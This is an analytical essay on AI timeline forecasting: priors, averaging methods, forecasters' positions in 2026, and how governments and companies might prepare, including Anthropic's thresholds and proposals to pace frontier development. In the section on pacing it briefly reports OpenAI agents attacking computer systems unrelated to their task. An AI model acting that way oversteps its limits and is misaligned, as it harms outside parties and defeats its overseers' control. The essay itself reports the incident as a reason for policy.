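Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of Laplace's rule but chose a lower first-year chance of AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 after looking at how often other ambitious projects succeed, such as technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. If the first-year chance is 1 in *X*, the formula becomes *m*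 / (*n* + *m* + *X* − 1). For the 16 years to the end of 2036, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

A trial can be a year, but Davidson also defined trials as fixed percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers or in the compute used for the largest systems.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
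| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The compute definition gives the highest probabilities because compute was growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can't be built the remaining 10%, and acknowledges setting these weights by intuition. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. More pessimistic inputs gave 1% and 5%, and more optimistic ones 18% and 35%.

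In Davidson's framework, decades of failure to build AGI are not strong evidence that it is far off, although this is a common argument for long timelines. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, someone would have to have believed in 1956, before the first failure, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Why direct evidence soon matters more

Davidson describes the forecast as that of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told only, once a year, how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. That person would not know that AI can now write large, complex programs mostly by itself. Another year without AGI would lower the 12% from Laplace's rule by about a tenth of a percentage point.

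Evidence about what AI can do changes the estimate much faster, because it multiplies the odds. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The table shows the effect of one such finding and of two independent ones.

| Starting probability | After one finding | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% |

The factor of ten is invented, and the prior still matters, especially for someone who began at 1%. But the update from 8% to 47% is larger than the gap between Davidson's lowest and highest priors. Davidson reasoned the same way after METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. He made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI was speeding up AI research more than he had expected and was also improving faster.

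### Averaging the probabilities

A forecaster can combine several people's forecasts as the surveys do, by averaging their probabilities for each date. The main choice is between the ordinary mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose three people give the first set of probabilities below for 2040 and the second set for 2028.

| Forecasts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
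|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% and 10% by 2040 | 43% | 40% |
| 30%, 5% and 0.5% by 2028 | 12% | just under 5% |

The choice of how to combine the forecasts hardly matters for the later date, but it changes the answer for the earlier one by a factor of two and a half, because the highest forecast for that date is sixty times the lowest. Forecasters tend to disagree by such large ratios about early dates, which are also the dates that people preparing for automated research most want to know about.

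Which average is better depends on why the three forecasters disagree. If one of them understands how AI research works and nobody can tell which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the combined probability is the mean, 12%. If all three understand it equally well and differ only because of noise in their judgement, the geometric mean is a good way to cancel the noise. The disagreement about automated research looks more like the first case. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about whether the feedback loop can run on software alone, and there is no reason to think the truth lies halfway between their views. That favours the mean for early dates. However, one overconfident forecaster can account for most of the mean. In this example, the forecaster who said 30% contributes ten of the twelve percentage points.

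### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging requires no assumption about where the forecasts came from, but readers often treat agreement between them as confirmation. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each sees evidence that raises their estimate to 50%. Someone who knew what both had seen should be at 90% if the two pieces of evidence were unrelated, but only at 50% if both people had read the same report.

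Much of the agreement among the November 2026 forecasts rests on METR's assessment of one company. That assessment was the main reason Lifland and colleagues changed their dates, and it also led to Davidson's strong update. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The forecasters also borrow from one another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped Cotra with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo had already deferred partly to Lifland and Greenblatt when choosing his August inputs.

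One way to avoid counting shared evidence several times is to average the estimates within each group that relies on the same evidence, and then average across the groups. If five people who rely on the same report say 60% and a sixth, with other evidence, says 20%, the plain mean is 53% and the grouped mean is 40%. Grouping can overcorrect, since the five may have read the report carefully and the sixth may be wrong. Both means are worth calculating to see how much the result depends on the grouping.

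### One milestone and one set of assumptions

Forecasts can be averaged only if they predict the same event. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by "timelines", from the development of a particular ability to the death of everyone. Even within AI research, the milestones differ. Greenblatt and Cotra forecast "parity", the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who works on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Parity is slightly easier to reach than full automation, which Greenblatt defines as the point at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. In spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation.

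Adding the median gap between two milestones to the median time to the first usually doesn't give the median time to the second. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, and the second is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6. Each stage has a median of 2 years, but the median total is 7, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the total long. Subtracting the median time to the first milestone from the median time to the second therefore gives 5 years, even though the median gap is 2. Greenblatt's forecasts show a smaller difference of the same kind. The medians for parity in AI research and for top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but Greenblatt expects the second to follow the first by about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

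Estimates also need to be checked for different assumptions about government action. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while Metaculus users' forecasts account for possible slowdowns. If those users on average gave a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent the event by April 2030, their 50% probability for that date would become 62.5% under the AI Futures Project's assumption.

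### Where the forecasters stood in late 2026

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast something close to full automation. The event he describes in *Automating AI Research* is a leading model that can train its own successor with no human involvement. The table lists his forecast with the other current positions. Some are several months old, and the survey of AI researchers is three years old.

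| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread | Date | Slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 | August 2026 | Assumes none |
| Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 | August 2026 | Assumes none |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 | August 2026 | Assumes none |
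| All AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | November 2026 | Assumes none that is substantial and deliberate |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | early 2031 | 30% by end of 2028 | spring 2026 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies, includes ordinary regulation |
| Ajeya Cotra | Parity in AI research | early 2030 | – | spring 2026 | – |
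| Clark | AI that trains its successor | 2028 | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 | – |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | November 2026 | – |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | April 2030 | Middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 (in October) | December 2026 | Includes any |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes by 2100 | 2050 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 | spring 2026 | Includes any |
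| AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 | late 2023 | Assumes science is undisturbed |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 20% by 2051, 80% by 2843 | late 2023 | – |

### Definitions or real disagreement

The medians in the table span 89 years. Two questions in the same survey have nearly identical definitions, yet their medians are 69 years apart, so most of the range comes from wording. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the framing can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

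Definitions have less effect on the forecasts of people who follow AI research closely. Greenblatt puts parity in AI research in early 2031 and a much broader milestone, which adds mining, manufacturing and fighting wars, in late 2034. Cotra's dates for two similar milestones are early 2030 and mid-2032. The broader definition therefore moves their dates back by two to four years.

Comparing forecasts of the same milestone shows how much the forecasters actually disagree. Cotra and Greenblatt are only a year apart on parity in AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together and use the same model, were 26 months apart on the automated coder in August, but the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were forty years apart. They disagreed far more about how long a serious obstacle could hold AI back than about what happens if there isn't one. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree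 the most. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an explosion before 2029, and Erdil gives the same event about 20%.

Forecasts also differ for a third reason, which is that they were made at different times. Metaculus users moved their median three years closer in about fourteen months, so a difference of a year or two between an old forecast and a new one may not reflect any disagreement.

### A rough combined estimate

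The table's estimates can be roughly pooled for one milestone, full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Clark gives 60% and Greenblatt 26%. Erdil gives 20% for an explosion that goes well beyond automating AI research, so Erdil's probability for this milestone should be at least 20%. AI Futures considers a superhuman AI researcher more likely than not by the end of 2027, so 70% is a reasonable guess for the end of 2028. The mean of the four is 44%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 43%.

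That figure probably understates the probability if there is no slowdown, because Clark and Greenblatt gave their estimates before METR's assessment and Erdil's estimate is a minimum. Assuming a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent the event would lower the figure to 33%.

The choice of forecasters matters more than the formula. Adding a fifth person who says 5%, which would not be an unusual view among AI researchers, lowers the mean to 36% and the geometric version to 30%. Most people who publish forecasts about automated research think it could happen soon, so a forecast pooled from them will tend to be early. Repeating the calculation for other years gives the full distribution, but few of these people have published enough percentiles for that, so whoever combines the forecasts has to fill in the gaps by judgement.

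### Deciding beforehand what would change the estimate

Forecasters who write down what result they expect, and how a different result would change their forecast, will find it harder to explain any new result as roughly what they expected. Greenblatt's published revisions are a good example because the reasons for them are specific enough to check.

| When | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | Main reason |
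|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | Large gains from reinforcement learning seemed possible that year |
| August 2025 | 15% | Progress was only somewhat faster than before |
| Spring 2026 | about 26% | Several models beat expectations |

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained the first cut. Very fast progress would have meant a time horizon of about eight hours by that August, but METR had measured GPT-5's at a little over two. Greenblatt then expected horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years. For AI to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance. Even then, full automation within another year seemed unlikely. Because Greenblatt gave specific numbers, readers can judge how surprising later results were.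 In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 110 days, much closer to 96 than to 170.

By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all done better than Greenblatt expected. With extra software to organise the work, AI had also done what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two very large programming projects. On tasks like these, where AI can easily check its own results, Greenblatt had expected a 50% horizon about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about twenty times as long. However, Redwood Research also reports that AI still showed poor judgement in many areas, and that its judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

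The first revision roughly halved the odds and the second doubled them, so the estimate ended about where it began. In August, a reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single model. The question seems fair in hindsight, although nobody could have known then how good the next few models would be. Greenblatt also admits the estimates are unstable, and had moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before publishing the spring figures.

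In April 2026 Greenblatt described in advance how evidence of a larger uplift would change the forecast. Anthropic's staff had just reported a 4x uplift, while Greenblatt's best guess was a labour uplift of about 1.55x. According to Redwood Research, if Greenblatt became convinced that the 4x figure was real, Greenblatt's median wait would fall from four years to about 1.3 for the automated coder, and from five years to 2.5 for parity in AI research. The median date for parity would then move from spring 2031 to autumn 2028.

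METR's assessment provides a rough test. Applying Cotra's method to METR's central figure gives a labour uplift of about 6x. That is higher than 4x, but it came seven months later, and some growth was expected by then. If the part of uplift above 1x doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, 1.55x in April would have grown to about 2.5x by November. An uplift of 6x in November is then about nine months ahead of that trend, whereas 4x in April would have been about twelve months ahead. By this reasoning, someone who shared Greenblatt's views in April should have made about three-quarters of the stated change, which puts their median for parity around mid-2029. METR's lowest plausible figure implies an uplift of only about 2.7x, which would justify hardly any change.

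A forecaster who would raise an estimate on seeing a certain result should also lower it if the result doesn't appear. Suppose the estimate is 30% and would rise to 60% after a result that has a 10% chance of appearing. If the result doesn't appear, the estimate should fall to about 27%, because the two revised estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 30%. If a forecaster can only think of results that would raise the estimate, it is already too low.

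Clark says that if AI can't train its own successor by the end of 2028, the current technology has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an outcome that Clark gives a 40% chance, since a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could also cause the delay. Missing the date should lengthen the forecast, but by how much depends on whether those other causes were present.

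Such tests need to be worded as carefully as the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The two programming projects arguably met the first test by spring 2026, but METR still doubted in June that AI could reliably automate frontier research projects of that length. For the second test, Claude led just over 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, though "led" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing.

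## Deciding how to prepare when the date is uncertain

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will automate AI research, and they probably won't agree before it happens. Governments, companies and researchers therefore have to decide how to prepare without knowing how long they have.

### Why the median is a poor guide

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. One takes four years and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The other takes one year and would cut it by 4. Neither helps unless it finishes before AI takes over AI research, so the expected benefit of each is the size of the cut multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

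| Chance of having one year | Chance of having four years | One-year programme | Four-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 3.8 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 25% | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |

The long programme is better whenever the chance of having at least four years is more than 40% of the chance of having at least one. The median date isn't enough to choose between the programmes, because two forecasters with the same median wait of three years could need different ones. If one gives a 95% chance of at least one year and a 45% chance of at least four, the long programme scores 4.5 points and the short one 3.8. If the other gives 90% and 30%, the long programme scores 3 and the short one 3.6.

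Making the long programme useful before it ends may remove the need to choose. If its first year delivered 3 of the 10 points, its expected benefit in the table's second row would be 80% of 3 plus 25% of 7, or 4.15 points, which is more than either original programme offers.

Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Broad Timelines* (2026) using a real forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, of when top-expert-dominating AI will arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that it would take less than a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. His median was four years, which Ord thinks almost everyone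 would take to mean three to five years.

Toby Ord once decided against writing another book because AI might arrive before it had any effect. A book takes about five years to make a difference, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He uses "transformative" for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An author who mainly wanted to avoid regret might still drop the project, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a planning error.

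The 80% figure depends on Ord's own timelines, which have a median of 2038. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody slowed it down. By their estimates, a five-year book would keep at most 65% of its value, and perhaps less than 35%.

### Which work to do first

Ord had already written about timing in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that people know less about an event the further away it is in time. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later find that another kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014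 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- **Setting the direction.** If a field is putting its effort into the wrong problem, an early correction saves more of that effort.
- **Building skills and influence.** A person or organisation that improves early has longer to use the improvement.
- **Growth.** Early recruits can bring in others, and early money can earn a return.
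- **Long chains of research.** Some results have to come before others, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Growing a movement can have the largest effect, but it takes time. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one extra member now becomes about 95 after 25 years, but fewer than two after three years.

Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the movement, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey in which experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the most prominent researchers put it at 2050. If only a few years were left, the advice would largely reverse, because researchers can already study models that may resemble the dangerous ones and a new movement would have little time to grow.

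Readers of Ord's essay also questioned how neatly the two kinds of work separate. One pointed out that doing interesting research attracts researchers better than talking about it, which attracts people who like to talk. Trying to solve a problem also teaches people which parts matter. Ord had accepted that some early research was worthwhile for reasons like these.

### Whether to favour the early dates

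Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accounts for uncertainty about the date. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on making it safe. If it comes early, only the people working now will have had that chance. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra researcher-year therefore helps ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth as much work.

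This gives a formula for how valuable work aimed at early arrival is, compared with work aimed at late arrival:

relative value = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

"Early" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so preparing for an early date came out about three times as valuable as preparing for a late one, even though late arrival seemed much more likely.

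The formula leaves out growth. In a second version, Cotton-Barratt assumed that all future work grows in proportion to what people have already done, so help given now also increases later work. The result then depends on the ratio of probabilities and how much work each problem has already received. The median guesses give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours late-date work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions, and tentatively concluded that people should do more for the early dates. The guesses varied so much that the first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with the highest.

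The ratio of probabilities has probably changed the most since 2015. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the two versions would give 15 and 3, so both would favour early dates. The other ratios have presumably changed too, because many more people now work on AI safety, which reduces the value of adding one more.

This reasoning has limits. The logarithmic rule implies that extra work is most valuable when there is least time, which can't be true of the last few weeks, when hardly any research could be finished. Work aimed at early dates also tends to depend on who is in power now. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a different sort of AI and a very different public mood. Plans built around today's companies and politicians would then lose much of their value.

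Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be planning too much around it and neglecting projects that take five years or more. This division of labour seems right. A ministry with no AI experts gains a lot from its first few, whatever the date, while another safety group with a two-year plan adds less because many groups already have one.

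### Acting on events instead of dates

Some preparations don't need a forecast, because people can agree in advance to act when they observe a particular event. Sarma and colleagues argue that the event that should trigger action depends on the policy.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
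| Support for research and infrastructure | All the time | Training people and building computing centres takes years |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Governments can measure the effects and adjust the response |

The last row applies only if governments build the system before they need it, because passing laws and setting up retraining and better unemployment insurance takes years. They can still wait to start using it.

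Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, followed this approach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also argues for flexibility because AI changes fast and a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that no longer make anyone safer.

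The present policy still has thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated research, which the company can reach in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models.
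2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra thinks it already has, based on the public version of METR's assessment. The definition's wording mostly supports that view. METR's central figure of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but the definition only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI plausibly be responsible. However, METR's range was wide, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

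Crossing the threshold would not stop development. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish reports that outside experts review. For the whole industry, it recommends a stricter standard, under which each company would make a strong argument that it could resist attacks by well-resourced states, that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard unless other companies do the same.

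The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning its promise to pause just as that promise became relevant. Anthropic's reply, that less careful companies would set the pace if it paused alone, is reasonable. But a threshold reassures outsiders much less when the same company sets it, judges whether it has been crossed, and chooses the response.

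A warning also has to come early enough for people to finish the preparations it triggers. If Anthropic reached its threshold in late 2026 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, people have about a year at most to respond. That might be enough time for the one-year programme but not for the four-year one. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder responses, might be sensible.

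Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and argue about what it means once AI reaches it. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating such events as reasons to reassess. That avoids binding anyone to a mistake, but it makes inaction easy. Naming in advance who will reassess, and how soon they must publish a decision, would reduce that problem without settling the decision beforehand.

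### Proposals to slow AI development

Slowing AI development would give every other preparation more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified capability level. The main proposals of 2026 differ in what would trigger a slowdown.

| Proposal | What sets off the restraint | What it would restrain |
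|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow automated AI development |
| Amodei, November | A company finishes training a more advanced model | Using that model to help build the next one |
| OpenAI, November | AI exceeds human ability by an agreed amount | Going further without adequate safeguards |

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories from the leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask for a slowdown. This request suits an uncertain date because the tools would cost little compared with a slowdown, and governments would not have to use them. Without them, a government that wanted to slow AI down might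 have no way to check whether companies or other countries were complying.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

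Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument applied to a slowdown, and it implies that a month gained now is worth more than one gained in 2023.

A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asks companies to start immediately on a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI may advance faster than governments can act.

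In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

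These waits would probably delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated them in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of the lower end of Amodei's "year or two".

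Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to wait 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI, so waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

A waiting period also gives testers time to examine each model before it can influence its successor, a benefit that the length of the delay doesn't capture. The restraint becomes stronger as development speeds up. A 60-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle between model generations by at most a third, but it could more than double a six-week cycle. The case for the 60-day version is therefore better than the figure of 126 days suggests, though 14 days is very little time to look for hidden faults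 in a model.

OpenAI's proposal limits how capable AI may become instead of how fast it improves. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This has an advantage over a fixed wait, which ends after 60 days whether or not the testers are satisfied. But it requires a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model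 more capable without making it better at predicting text.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest firms have shaped regulation to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's role, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. But Karpf considers an unregulated race the worst option, and objects to the industry policing itself.

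The charge fits some rules better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a rich company can bear more easily than a small one, so Anthropic could well gain from them. But Anthropic applies the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, and a law that did the same would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. A lawmaker worried about capture could keep the waiting period, exempt small developers from the expensive requirements, and have someone other than the leading companies set the measures.

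Others doubt that there is any self-improvement to pace. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train", and another critic says the growing share of code written by AI shows only that the technology is helpful. METR's later assessment makes these doubts harder to defend, because it measured how fast the models were improving and not just how much code they wrote.

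### The costs of being wrong in either direction

If AI automates research before governments are ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If governments prepare now and the automation comes decades later, they will have spent money and effort that could have gone to other problems, and unnecessary rules will have done damage. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

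A common argument is that preparing too little does far more harm than preparing too much. Suppose an unprepared country would lose 100 units from early arrival, and preparation would halve that loss. A measure that costs 5 units is then worth taking if the chance of early arrival is above 10%, and one that costs 25 units if the chance is above 50%. The estimates combined in the previous section range from about 20% to 70% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. All of those forecasters could support the 5-unit measure, but they would disagree about the 25-unit one.

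Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. If early arrival would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the expensive measure is worth taking at a probability of just 0.5%. The harm done by precautions is also easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Strict rules may protect large companies from competition, restrict open-source development, and hold back AI that people could use for defence.

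Governments can separate measures that help under any timeline from those that make sense only under some. The first group includes technical experts in government, the ability to test models, and systems for tracking progress. For example, the think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements and waiting to see how AI affects jobs. A government that chooses either of these should say which timeline it is assuming and when it will review that assumption.

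Ord uses restrictions on chip exports to China as an example of a policy that could help or harm the United States depending on when the decisive period comes. The restrictions may preserve an American lead if it comes soon. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had about 13 years to do so.

The loss of credibility is harder to quantify. Cotton-Barratt points out that worrying about a 1% chance of early AI will usually look foolish afterwards, even if the estimate was right, which discourages people from preparing. Ord expects some of this reaction in 2027, because many people heard that the scenario *AI 2027* was a firm prediction. If the public concludes that the warnings were false, it may ignore better-founded ones later. Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing the whole range of dates, and governments by justifying their preparations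 with a probability instead of a deadline.

Ord advises ministers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't. The mayor also can't wait for certainty, because by then it will be too late for most of the useful precautions.
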